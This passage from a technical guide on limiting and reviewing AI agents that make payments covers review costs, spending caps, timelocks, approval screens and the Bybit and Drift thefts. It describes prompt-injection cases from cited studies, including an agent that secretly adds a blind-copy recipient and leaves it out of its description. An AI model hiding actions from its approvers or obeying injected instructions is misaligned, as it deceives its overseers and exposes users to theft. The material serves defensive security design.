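| A cap holds the loss to $10,000 | $10 | $1 in losses + $20 = $21 |

Capping the agent's payments at $10,000 costs less than having a person review every payment. The cap would also block honest invoices above $10,000, but the company can send those to a reviewer and let the agent pay the rest. If 2% of payments are above the cap and a bad one among them still costs $100,000, the average cost per payment is 98% of $10 (capped, no review) plus 2% of $30 (reviewed, no cap), or $10.40. Over 10,000 payments a year, that comes to $104,000, compared with $300,000 for reviewing everything.

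The review cost, r, and the catch rate, c, are both easy to get wrong. Staff who have just approved several hundred good invoices may catch fewer than 90% of the bad ones. If they catch only 50%, the break-even loss rises to $40,000. The review cost also includes any money lost through delay. If same-day payment earns a $50 discount and review takes until the next day, losing the discount raises the cost of each review to $70. At a 90% catch rate, the break-even loss is then about $77,800.

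### When the bad actions come from an attacker

The calculation so far assumes that bad payments are rare, independent accidents. That may be reasonable for misread invoices, but it is wrong once someone has taken control of the agent or stolen its key, because every payment from then on may be fraudulent.

At 10,000 payments a year with the $10,000 cap, ordinary mistakes cost $100,000 a year. Reviewing every payment would save $90,000 of that but cost $200,000, so the company would skip review if mistakes were the only risk. But if the cap applies to each payment and nothing limits the total, an attacker who takes over the agent can empty the $40 million treasury. With a 5% chance of a takeover each year, the expected loss is $2 million a year. Review that stopped only half of these attacks would save $1 million a year, well above its $200,000 cost.

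With the limit of $50,000 in any 24 hours and a 36-hour revocation time, a takeover costs at most $100,000. The expected loss from takeovers is then $5,000 a year, and review that stops half of them saves $2,500. Together with the $90,000 saved on ordinary mistakes, review saves $92,500 a year but costs $200,000, so with the limit on the total in place, the company is again better off without review.

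An attacker also makes reviewers less reliable. If each false invoice had an independent 10% chance of approval, the chance that ten in a row would pass is one in ten billion. But an attacker who finds an invoice that passes can copy it. If the reviewer approved it because it looked like a familiar supplier's, the next nine will probably pass for the same reason, and the chance that all ten pass is then nearer 10%. Accidental errors can be linked too, as when a supplier file with the wrong currency makes a whole morning's payments wrong.

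Review can also be worth more than the formula suggests, because the formula counts only the payment being reviewed. If a reviewer catches one fraudulent payment and has the agent's key cancelled straight away, that prevents all the later ones too. To get this benefit, the company needs a rule that a suspicious proposal leads to an investigation, because if the reviewer only rejects the payment, the attacker can try again.

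The formula also gives the same weight to a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $100,000 and a one-in-400,000 chance of losing the whole $40 million treasury, though the company might not survive the second loss.

The agent's own record can't show that a large loss is rare enough. After n actions without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 10,000 payments without a failure, it could still be as high as about one in 3,300. If one call can lose $40 million, the average loss could then be as high as about $12,000 per call.

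The company should therefore lower the limit on any call that could ruin the company, or require approval for it, even when review isn't worth the money under the formula. One reviewer who catches 90% of bad actions may not be enough for such a call.

### When waiting for approval costs more

Waiting for approval can do harm when the agent's job is to stop something. At Resolv, collecting the signatures for the emergency pause took about an hour while the thief was still active.

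Suppose an agent monitors a lending protocol and notices what looks like a theft in progress, at $1 million a minute. Getting a person's approval to pause takes ten minutes, and a needless pause costs $50,000 in lost business. If q is the chance that the alarm is real, pausing at once is better when

q × $10 million > (1 − q) × $50,000

This holds whenever q is above about 0.5%, so the agent should pause even if only one alarm in 200 is real. A person can review the evidence afterwards and lift a mistaken pause.

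The alarm still needs to be well tuned. If the agent raises twenty alarms a day, a theft would have to occur every ten days for one alarm in 200 to be real. The true share is probably far lower, and at $50,000 each the needless pauses would cost $1 million a day. The owner could let the agent pause once a week without approval and require a person to approve any further pause.

More people and programs can usually hold the power to stop an operation than the power to start one, because stopping has a smaller worst case. Each additional holder of a minting key creates another opportunity for theft, but adding holders of a pause key makes it more likely that someone can respond in time.

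The effect is large at night and on weekends. Suppose five people can sign a pause, and each has a 20% chance of being reachable at 2 am on a Sunday. If any one of them can pause, the chance that enough of them can be reached is 67%. If three must sign, it is below 6%. An agent that can pause by itself avoids this problem as long as it is running.

Algithami applies the same reasoning to stopping the agent. An agent that can sign autonomously needs a kill switch that works "without waiting for on-chain governance or human coordination across time zones."

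Some actions that stop things are dangerous, though. Deleting a server stops it, but nobody can simply switch it back on. Pausing a lending market may prevent borrowers from repaying or block the sale of collateral while its price falls, so losses can grow. An attacker might also trigger a pause after betting that the protocol's token will fall. A safer pause blocks new loans and withdrawals of collateral but still allows repayments, and it expires unless a person renews it. The case for granting the authority to pause freely depends on these details, which someone has to check in the code.

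### A rule for each function

Few jobs fit entirely into one design. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system should authorise each action separately, reads as well as writes, instead of trusting an agent broadly from the start. The paper also cites a count of 177,436 public agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions, so one agent may well combine functions with very different worst cases.

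An owner can settle the design for each function in this order:

1. If the job doesn't need the function, don't grant it.
2. If the function only reads, grant it when the organisation could bear the disclosure of everything it returns. Otherwise, remove the sensitive data or restrict who receives the output.
3. If the function changes something, calculate its worst case with the enforced limits in place. If the organisation couldn't bear that loss, or can't find a bound, let the agent only propose.
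4. If the organisation could bear the loss, compare what review saves with what it costs, including the cost of waiting. Let the agent execute when review costs more than it saves.

An emergency pause usually passes the last test without a special exception, because the loss from a false pause is bearable and the loss from waiting is large. The hard case is a function that is too dangerous for the agent to execute alone and too urgent to wait for approval, such as moving the whole treasury to a new account during an attack. The owner then has to change the function, for example by letting the agent move money only to one address that the owner chose in advance, so that a thief with the agent's key gains much less.

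For the invoice agent, the rule might give these results:

| Function | Design | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices and purchase orders | Read-only | The company could bear their disclosure |
| Read the payroll file | Not granted | Paying suppliers doesn't require it |
| Pay an approved supplier up to $10,000 | Execution, within $50,000 in any 24 hours | At most $100,000 can leave in 36 hours |
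| Pay a larger invoice | Proposal | Review saves $90 and costs $20 |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Proposal | Payments that other people approve could go to a thief |
| Put a payment on hold | Execution | A person can release it the next morning |
| Raise the agent's own limits | Not granted | The other limits would no longer bind |

The owner also has to check what the functions allow in combination. An agent that can pay $10,000 without review might split a $30,000 invoice into three payments, so the reviewer never sees it. A limit on total payments to each supplier would catch this. Reading customer data and sending email may each be acceptable alone, but together they let the agent send the data to a stranger. Surapani and colleagues list limits on this kind of aggregation among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

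What the agent reads can also influence what it executes. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent needs permission to read an email inbox, which is also a source of hostile instructions. The company should therefore assume that anyone who can send the agent an invoice may be able to trigger any action the agent can execute. The company should also give the agent separate credentials for reading and paying, so that nobody can move money with a leaked reading credential.

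## Reviewing what an agent proposes

The invoice agent can propose payments above $10,000 but cannot make them itself. The company can handle these proposals with an unsigned draft, a multisig or a timelock, and the choice determines what happens if nobody reviews them.

### From draft to effect

The agent fills in the payment as an unsigned draft, which the finance manager checks and signs with a key that the agent can't reach. The draft can't move any money until the manager signs it, so the supplier has to wait if the manager is on holiday.

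With a multisig, someone submits a proposal containing the exact instructions, the members sign it one at a time, and the account can carry out the instructions once enough of them have signed. Trail of Bits points out that this can happen immediately after the last signature, leaving a security team no time to respond.

The agent may hold one of the keys. If the account needs two signatures out of five and the agent signs its own proposal, one person's approval is enough. A company that wants two people to check every payment must then raise the threshold to three or let the agent submit proposals without signing them.

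A timelock reverses the default by holding an action in a queue for a fixed time and then letting it go ahead unless someone cancels it. Suppose the agent can queue payments by itself, the delay is 24 hours, and the finance team checks the queue at 9 am on weekdays. A payment queued at 6 pm on Friday can go out at 6 pm on Saturday, but nobody sees it until Monday, so the agent has in effect executed it alone.

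The team will see every payment in time only if the delay is longer than the longest gap between checks plus the time it takes to understand and cancel a payment. The gap is 72 hours over an ordinary weekend, and a public holiday adds another day. Automatic alerts can shorten the gap, but only if they reach someone who can cancel the payment. Trail of Bits calls an unmonitored timelock "worthless" and cites Beanstalk, a blockchain project that lost its money despite a one-day timelock because nobody was watching the queue.

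### What a reviewer must see

A blockchain wallet receives an action as a string of digits. To send someone 10,000 USDC on Ethereum, it calls the USDC contract with data that begins with a9059cbb, the code for the function "transfer". The recipient's address follows, and then the amount, 2540be400. This is ten billion written in base sixteen, and the contract counts in millionths of a dollar. Few people can check this by eye, so the reviewer needs software that decodes the data into a function name and labelled arguments. The reviewer also needs to see which contract the wallet will call, because the same data sent to another contract would move a different token or run different code.

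Prompts in ordinary software are often no clearer. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

The screen should also show a simulated result, with the changes to balances, permissions and code. The simulation may go out of date, so a reviewer should repeat it shortly before a timelock expires.

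Sometimes the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and nothing in the request shows where the file's contents came from.

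Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one screen and judged 12 proposals, half of them harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful proposals approved | Harmless proposals approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Arguments, the user's original instruction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
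| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 people per screen, the difference from the full log could be due to chance. Stating it made no difference when the harm depended on several steps in sequence, as reviewers approved 7 of 30 such proposals with either screen.

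The agent should not write the description that a reviewer relies on to approve its action. In an example from *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), a user asks an agent to email a report to the user's boss. The agent adds a blind copy to an outside address and leaves it out of its description. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all accepted the request when shown the agent's description, and all refused it when shown a card that separate software had built from the call itself. This experiment shows how much the source of the text can matter, but it doesn't show how often people would notice the extra address. The approval screen can still include the agent's explanation if it is labelled as the agent's.

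### Binding the approval to the action

An accurate screen doesn't help if a different action runs afterwards. To prevent this, software outside the agent's control can handle each approval as follows:

1. It converts the proposed call into a standard form and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the call changes.
2. It builds the reviewer's screen from the same standard form.
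3. The reviewer's device signs the hash together with a one-time number and an expiry time.
4. Before executing, the software computes the hash again from the call it is about to run. It refuses if the hash differs, the approval has expired or someone has already used it.

European payment rules contain a similar requirement. Kodathala and colleagues explain that a customer's authentication code must apply to a particular amount and payee, and that changing either invalidates the code. Many agent systems are less strict. In the same paper, Kodathala and colleagues examined ten agent runtimes, the software that runs an agent's steps. In four of the eight where they could measure how approvals were bound to actions, the executed action could differ from the one the reviewer had approved.

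The hash must cover everything that determines what the action does. If a reviewer approves "pay supplier 17 $30,000" and the payment system looks up the bank account later, anyone who changes the supplier's record in between can redirect the money. The approval should therefore include the account number. For the same reason, an approval to run a script should include a hash of the script's contents as well as its name.

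Multisig signatures already have this kind of binding, because each one covers the full transaction. Thieves still took more than $1.6 billion in total from Bybit and Drift, two blockchain businesses with human-controlled multisigs, even though the members' signatures were genuine and matched the instructions that ran.

### Bybit: several signers, one false screen

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept a large reserve of ether in a multisig that used software from a company called Safe and required at least three signers. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) describes how, on 21 February 2025, the signers approved what looked like a routine transaction and lost more than $1.4 billion. The theft was the largest in cryptocurrency on record until October 2026, when hackers took $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, according to *Gone in 20 minutes,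 how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The attackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer and used it to alter the web page where Bybit's signers reviewed transactions. The page displayed a legitimate transaction but sent a different one to the signing devices, according to BlockSec's *#2 Bybit Incident* (2026). That transaction replaced the wallet's code with code that gave the attackers control. CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability* reports that Safe and the investigation by Bybit and two security firms reached the same conclusion about the page.

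All the signers used that page, as Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) notes, so each additional signature repeated the same mistake. Suppose three signers each have a 10% chance of missing a bad transaction. If their mistakes were independent, the chance of all three missing it would be 0.1%. If there were also a 1% chance that their shared page was false, and a false page fooled everyone, the chance of a bad transaction passing would rise to about 1.1%. Two more signers using the same page would lower it only to 1.0%.

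A check on a separate device could have exposed the difference. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) lists the lack of such a check among the immediate causes, but also calls it unrealistic to expect ordinary users to compare raw data across several devices. The post promotes a standard that makes transactions readable at the point of signing. An exchange moving a billion dollars, though, can easily afford a second computer and ten minutes of a specialist's time.

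### Drift: signatures that did not expire

BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) uses blockchain records and Drift's first timeline to reconstruct a theft from Drift Protocol, a trading platform on the blockchain Solana that is unrelated to the sales chatbot Drift. A multisig with five members controlled the platform's administrative powers, and any two members could authorise a change that took effect without delay. Signed transactions on Solana normally expire quickly, but an optional feature called a durable nonce keeps them valid indefinitely. By 23 March 2026, at least two members had signed transactions that used this feature, apparently because someone had misled them about what they were signing.

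Four days later a planned change of membership invalidated those signatures. By 30 March the attacker had again obtained enough signatures. BlockSec suggests that the change may even have helped the attacker, because members expect unusual signing requests during a handover.

At about 16:05 UTC on 1 April, the attacker used the signatures to gain control of the platform. They made it accept a nearly worthless token as valuable collateral, loosened the withdrawal limits and took out real assets in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes. BlockSec estimated the loss at $285 million. Drift's *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* (2026) later put it at $295.4 million and attributed the attack to a group linked to North Korea.

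Drift paused the platform at 18:31, nearly two and a half hours after the takeover. Even a pause within 15 minutes might have come too late. A one-day timelock on changes of administrator would have given the team time to cancel the change, provided someone was watching the queue. An expiry time on the signatures would have forced the attacker to use them soon after obtaining them. Drift has since announced timelocks with alerts and dedicated signing devices, and has removed the durable nonce feature from its signing process.

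The low threshold also mattered. Suppose a misleading request has a 20% chance of fooling any one member, and an attacker can try all five. The chance of fooling at least two is 26%, so this multisig is easier to trick than a single signer. With a threshold of three, the chance falls to about 6%. Prompt reporting helps even more. If members receive the request one at a time and the first to recognise it warns the rest, an attacker who needs two signatures has to fool the first two members, which has a 4% chance.

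### Review at high volume

The signers at Bybit and Drift were handling a few important transactions, but a busy agent can ask for approval hundreds of times a day. Reviewers may then stop reading the requests.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone proves little. But a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers suggests that many people approve by habit. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

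The testers weren't working on their own projects, so developers whose own work is at risk might do better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was introducing an automatic checker to replace most of these prompts. Still, other research also finds high approval rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who answered prompts while an agent worked approved 40% of the overreaching actions those prompts showed them.

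Many users avoid prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action. Some reports fall into both groups.

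A company can check in advance whether its reviewers will have enough time. Suppose one person has two hours a day for reviewing:

| Proposals per day | Time available for each | Time needed at 33 seconds each | Time needed at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 minutes | 11 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 100 | 72 seconds | 55 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 400 | 18 seconds | 3 hours 40 minutes | 33 hours 20 minutes |

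The median of 33 seconds for the consequence screen comes from Hossain and colleagues' study, where the cases were short and invented. Checking a real contract change could easily take more than five minutes. At 400 proposals a day, a better screen won't help much, because the reviewer has only about as long for each proposal as the volunteers spent on the short description, when they approved 55% of the harmful proposals.

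### Fewer and better approvals

Paid testers answering a stream of routine prompts caught only one dangerous command in seven, so critics can reasonably argue that human review gives little protection. But Claude Code's actual users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, which suggests that people do think about some requests. A plan doesn't specify each action, so approving one shouldn't authorise an irreversible step within it.

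Fixed rules can reduce the reviewer's load by deciding the easy cases. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that first refuses anything on a list of dangerous actions, then approves anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person.

Suppose an agent makes 400 proposals on each of 250 working days, and one in 1,000 is bad, or 100 a year. A hurried reviewer who checks every proposal and catches 45% of the bad ones stops 45. If rules approve 380 proposals a day automatically, the reviewer has six minutes for each of the remaining 20 and might catch 80% of the bad ones among them. At that rate, the company stops more bad proposals than before if the rules send at least 57 of the 100 to the reviewer. If they send 90, the reviewer stops 72.

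Bad permission rules can protect users less than tired reviewers do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an analysis of the first 94 participants found that people who wrote their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who answered prompts. The list of automatic approvals should be based on the calculated worst case for each function, and a user tired of prompts shouldn't be able to extend it with one click.

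Software can also reject malformed proposals before anyone sees them. For the invoice agent, these include a payment without an invoice number, an amount that doesn't match the purchase order and a bank account that differs from the supplier's record. The software should reject proposals that fail in simulation too. At Bybit, a check outside the altered page could have rejected any supposed transfer that also changed the wallet's code.

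Automatic checks can go further than matching fields. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files an agent has used and blocks actions that break the user's original instruction. In tests with two small language models, blocking reduced the number of attack runs in which harmful actions went ahead from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model, and from 58 to 7 for the other. The number of harmless tasks completed fell by only four in 120 for each model. But when the monitor could observe only part of what the agent did and blocked every uncertain case, the agent completed 77% of harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing.

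A second reviewer helps only by catching what the first one misses. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its study and let 116 through, and the human testers caught six of those. The testers would probably have caught more if they had worked from different information than the checker did. For a rare, large payment, one person could review the proposal on screen, another could decode the transaction on a separate computer, and a third could phone the supplier on a number already on file. This takes too long for routine work. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

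A manipulated agent may also send so many requests that someone eventually approves a bad one. Kodathala and colleagues could test seven agent runtimes for a limit on approval requests within a run, and none had one. The company can set a daily maximum, merge duplicates, and suspend the agent's right to propose after several refusals until someone finds out why they occurred.

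## Limiting what an executing agent can sign

The invoice agent can make payments of up to $10,000 without anyone reviewing them. For those payments, the company relies entirely on the payment system to limit what the agent's key can authorise. Seven kinds of limit are possible, and each bounds a different part of the damage.

| Limit | Example | Damage it bounds | Damage it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
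| Permitted functions | Pay and hold, nothing else | Rules out whole kinds of harm, such as deleting or minting | Harmful uses of the permitted functions |
| Permitted targets and recipients | Accounts of approved suppliers | Who can receive the money | A dishonest supplier or a false supplier record |
| Argument range | An interest rate between 2% and 8% | How extreme a setting can become | Harmful values within the range |
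| Amount per action | $10,000 | The loss from a single mistake | Repetition |
| Amount per period | $50,000 in any 24 hours | The total before revocation | A slow theft that nobody notices |
| Expiry | Seven days | How long a stolen or forgotten key works | Everything until that date |
| Required condition | A deposit worth at least as much as the tokens minted | Actions with nothing behind them | False data about the condition |

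The last row is the check that Resolv's minting contract lacked.

A limit on how far a setting can move in one step must be paired with a limit on how often it can move. If an agent can change an interest rate by half a percentage point per call, twenty calls can move it by ten points. Aave's contracts restrict both the size of some automated changes and the time between them.

Key expiry matters most when fraud goes unnoticed. With a daily limit of $50,000, a year of fraud could cost $18.3 million, but a key that expires after seven days limits the loss to $350,000. This works only if a person reviews the payments before renewing the key, so automatic renewal by a script removes the protection.

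### A permitted function with a free recipient

Suppose the company pays its suppliers in USDC and restricts the agent's key to one function, transfer, on the USDC token contract. A thief with the key can't upgrade contracts or change roles, but can still send the company's whole balance to their own address, because whoever calls transfer chooses the recipient and the amount.

The company therefore has to restrict the recipient specified inside the call, because the destination of the transaction is the USDC contract, whoever receives the money. Limiting the transaction's amount field wouldn't restrict the transfer either, because that field counts ether, the blockchain's native currency, and is zero for a USDC transfer of any size.

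Another standard token function, approve, gives an address the right to withdraw tokens later. No tokens move when the agent calls it, so a rule that only adds up outgoing payments would miss it. A function that bundles several calls can hide any of these, so the policy check has to test each call in the bundle or refuse the whole bundle.

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested payment rules in a simulated bank, using 14 language models and 4,371 attacks that people had written for a public contest. One configuration allowed payments of up to $50,000 to any recipient. When an automatic check enforced that rule, a model requested a payment in 1,909 test runs, and a payment went through in 1,904 of them. The check worked correctly, since the policy permitted the payments.

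### Midnight resets and rolling budgets

A daily budget can reset at midnight or apply to any 24-hour period. If a thief gets the invoice agent's key at 8 pm on Saturday and the company revokes it at 8 am on Monday, the thief can spend up to three daily budgets with a midnight reset, but only two with a rolling 24-hour limit.

| Time | $50,000 budget, reset at midnight | $50,000 in any 24 hours |
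|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 8 pm | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Midnight, start of Sunday | $50,000 | Nothing |
| Sunday, 8 pm | Nothing | $50,000 |
| Midnight, start of Monday | $50,000 | Nothing |
| Total by Monday, 8 am | $150,000 | $100,000 |

In the worst case the fixed budget always permits one allowance more than the rolling one:

D = L × (⌊T/W⌋ + 2)

As before, L is the limit, W the window and T the revocation time.

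A rolling budget requires storing the time of each payment, which incurs fees on a blockchain. A contract can instead store hourly totals and count the current hour plus the 24 before it. This is slightly stricter than an exact 24-hour limit and never allows more spending. The company could also keep the midnight reset and halve the budget to $25,000. Spending in any 24-hour period could then not exceed $50,000, but the agent would have only half as much to spend each day.

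Simultaneous requests can break either kind of budget. Suppose the agent has spent $45,000 and sends ten requests for $5,000 at once. If the software reads the total for all ten before recording any of them, all ten pass and the total reaches $95,000. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a design that places spending rules between agents and their keys. It avoids this problem by checking the budget and reserving the amount in a single step. The reservation stays in place once a signed transaction has left the signer, even if the payment seems to have failed, because the agent could still send it.

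Restricting payments to working hours can reduce the bound further. If the agent can pay only from nine to five on weekdays, and someone checks the payments and can revoke the key before nine each working day, a takeover costs at most one allowance of $50,000. The check has to come before nine because, as Wang warns, an attacker can queue payments for the moment the window opens and spend the rest of the day's budget within seconds.

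### One payment from model to contract

Suppose the agent has to pay invoice 4411, for 8,200 USDC, and the company holds its USDC in an account controlled by a smart contract. A well-separated system handles the payment like this:

1. The model generates a short piece of structured text: pay invoice 4411. Nothing has happened yet.
2. The agent's software reads the text and sends a request to a policy service on another machine. Its credential lets it make requests but not sign.
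3. The policy service looks up the invoice and the supplier. It then builds the transaction, a call to transfer with the supplier's stored address and the amount.
4. The service runs the policy checks on that transaction and reserves $8,200 of the agent's budget. If a check fails, it refuses the request or passes it to a person.
5. The signer, which accepts requests only from the policy service, signs exactly that transaction.
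6. The company's account on the blockchain checks the signature and any limits of its own, then calls the USDC contract.
7. The USDC contract checks that the calling account has 8,200 USDC and moves the money. It applies none of the company's rules.
8. The policy service records the payment.

In the third step, the service does not rely on the agent's description of the payment. If the agent's software builds the transaction, the service has to decode it and check the decoded values. Otherwise, an agent could declare a payment of $50 and submit one for $50,000. In Wang's design, the signer also rejects bare hashes, because it can't determine what action a hash represents.

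Looking up the address also protects against ordinary mistakes, since the model never has to reproduce a long account number. Stored details can still be wrong from the start, or a thief can change them in the supplier record. *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (2026) stores payment details this way and overstates the protection when it concludes that they "can never be tampered or hallucinated".

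### Where to enforce a limit

A company can put the same $10,000 limit in the model's prompt, the agent's software, a separate signing service or the contract that holds the money.

| Place | What defeats it |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A model error, a prompt injection or a stolen key |
| Agent's software | An intruder on the agent's machine, or any other route from the agent to the key |
| Separate signing service | Control of the service or of its administrator's account |
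| Contract | A bug in the contract, or a key that can change its rules |

Uchibeke's experiment compares relying on the model to obey a limit with enforcing the limit through a check outside the model. In the configurations that permitted only certain recipients, the models acting alone paid someone else in 140 of 76,842 test runs. With the check, they did so in none of 69,297. Uchibeke's company develops the check, but the result is unsurprising, since comparing an address with a list is simple. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.38% of attackers' sessions.

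The attackers obtained most of the 140 payments by typing text that imitated the output of the bank's own recipient check and showed the payee as already approved. This worked on seven of the 14 models at least once. The outside check never read the conversation, so the forged text had no effect on it.

The check still allowed payments to approved recipients in 25,370 of the runs, all of which began with an attack. Uchibeke doesn't claim that those payments were legitimate. Checking payments against a recipient list controls where money goes but doesn't establish whether the company owes it.

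A check in the agent's software is stronger than a prompt, but only if every route to the key passes through it. Wang makes this a condition of the whole AESP design, because the guarantee is void if a compromised agent can call the signing function directly. The records that the check relies on need the same protection, since an agent that can't reach the signer but can edit the file with its running total can reset the total to zero and start again. Wang therefore keeps the rules, the budget counters and the signer together in a separate process, and requires the owner's signature for any change to the rules.

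A signing service can also keep the key in hardware that never releases it, so a thief can't copy the key and use it elsewhere. But anyone who controls the agent can still ask the hardware for signatures. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, tested this kind of attack on three models that follow injected instructions. Attacks succeeded in 18.1% of 144 trials without further protection, and in none with all of the paper's checks in place.

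Two of those checks provided most of the protection. When the operator knew in advance which document the agent should sign, the service compared the submitted document's hash with the one the operator had registered. When nobody could know this in advance, a person had to approve the request. Sambrook and Sovio also used a language model to judge whether each request matched the user's intention, but it approved a substitute document with a plausible file name in all 60 trials.

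Limits in the contract hold even if both the agent and the signing service are compromised. If the invoice agent's $50,000 limit is also in the contract, an intruder who controls the service can't exceed it with the agent's key. But a contract has no access to the company's purchase orders, its rules are usually public, and every check adds fees. The company can put the total and the recipient list in the contract and have the signing service match invoices to purchase orders.

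### Smart accounts and session keys

An ordinary Ethereum account has one key, which can authorise anything the account can do. A smart account is a contract whose code determines which signatures it accepts for which actions. *EIP-4337*, usually called ERC-4337, defines a common way to send instructions to such accounts. The user or agent signs a UserOperation, a record of the account, the call it should make and the fees. A shared contract called the EntryPoint first calls the account's validateUserOp function, which checks the signature. If the operation passes, the EntryPoint calls the account again to carry it out.

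A session key is a secondary key that an account accepts only for specified actions, amounts and times. ERC-4337 doesn't define session keys, but it leaves the use of the signature field to each account, so a developer can write an account that accepts one. Algithami lists time bounds, permitted functions and spending limits among the rules such accounts can contain. An auditor has to read an account's code to find out which ones it contains.

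The standard provides for time limits. The account returns a start time and an end time from validateUserOp, and the operation is valid only between them. If the end time is zero, the operation never expires, so session keys never expire on an account that returns zero by default.

Some limits can't be checked during validation. The operators who collect UserOperations simulate validation before submitting them, so the result must not depend on anything that might change in between, such as the current time. That rules out checking a rolling 24-hour total or a collateral ratio that depends on another contract's price. Ethereum's *ERC-7562* applies these restrictions only to validation, so the account can still check both during execution. If a check fails there, no tokens move, but the account may still have to pay the network fee. A thief could use a session key to waste money on failing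 operations, so the key also needs a fee limit.

Limits on a session key don't restrict any other key. In the usual setup, the owner's key can still move everything, so the agent must never be able to use it. *Write-Domain Separation and Non-Custodial Enforcement* (2026) points out that a token contract checks which account is calling, not the wallet's policy. If the account has already approved another contract to withdraw its USDC, that contract can still do so without going through the account's checks.

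Under Ethereum's *ERC-7715*, an application asks a wallet for a permission, such as an allowance of a certain token, and can, but need not, add rules such as an expiry date. The wallet may grant something different from the request, and if the application permits adjustment, the wallet can increase the allowance as well as reduce it. An auditor should therefore read the permission that the wallet granted. The standard provides ways to list and revoke permissions but does not specify how the wallet enforces them.

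Ethereum's *ERC-7710* describes a way to use such permissions and names AI agents as one application. The agent sends its proposed action and proof of its permission to a contract called a delegation manager, which checks the proof and then calls the account. The standard leaves the form of the limits to each manager, and the account relies on the manager to apply them correctly. A faulty manager can therefore allow any action that the account lets the manager take.

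Wallets differ in the limits they add to delegated permissions. MetaMask's *Delegation* describes "caveat enforcers", which apply rules to a delegated permission. MetaMask's *Get granted permissions* shows a permission of type erc20-token-periodic, which sets a token budget per period, but an auditor can't tell from the name alone whether the budget resets at fixed intervals or applies over a rolling window. Porto's *wallet_grantPermissions* requires an expiry date, at least one spending limit and at least one restriction on calls, and also lets the user cap fees.

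### Tokens in cloud services

Cloud services can limit access tokens in similar ways. Amazon's cloud can issue credentials that last only 15 minutes, which leaves little time to use a stolen copy. A short lifetime helps less against an intruder who is still on the agent's machine and can collect each new token as it arrives. Some servers also accept a signed token without looking it up, so revoking access takes at least until the token expires.

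OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one application access to another, attaches scopes to a token. A scope is a label such as "read mail", and each service defines what its labels permit. Scopes usually restrict which functions an agent can call but not the arguments it passes, so a scope called "payments" might let the agent pay anyone any amount. A 2023 extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a token specify an amount and a payee.

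Other credentials let the holder narrow them before passing them on. The best-known design is the macaroon, which Google researchers and their colleagues introduced in 2014. A macaroon contains a list of restrictions and ends in a code. To add a restriction such as "invoice 4411 only", the holder computes a new code from the old code and the restriction, then passes on only the new one. The recipient can add more restrictions in the same way, but can't remove one, because that would require recovering the earlier code.

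### A policy for the invoice agent

The following policy runs in the signing service. It allows only what it lists, and the agent can't edit the policy or the records the policy uses.

```
KEY invoice-agent
  expires after 7 days; only the finance manager can renew it
  refuse every action not listed below

READ invoices and purchase orders
  allow, with a separate key that cannot pay

HOLD a payment
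  allow up to 20 a day; only a person can release a hold

PAY invoice_number            (finish one request before starting the next)
  invoice  = the stored invoice with this number
  order    = the purchase order that a person approved for it
  supplier = the approved supplier named in that order

  refuse if the key has expired or a person has frozen payments
  refuse if the invoice, order or supplier is missing
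  refuse if the invoice is on hold or already paid
  refuse if the amount is zero or less, or not in US dollars
  refuse if payments on this order would exceed its approved value

  propose if the amount is above $10,000
  propose if the supplier's bank details changed in the last 7 days
  propose if this key's payments to the supplier over the last 7 days,
          including this one, would exceed $10,000

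  refuse if this key's payments over the last 24 hours,
         including this one, would exceed $50,000

  record the payment
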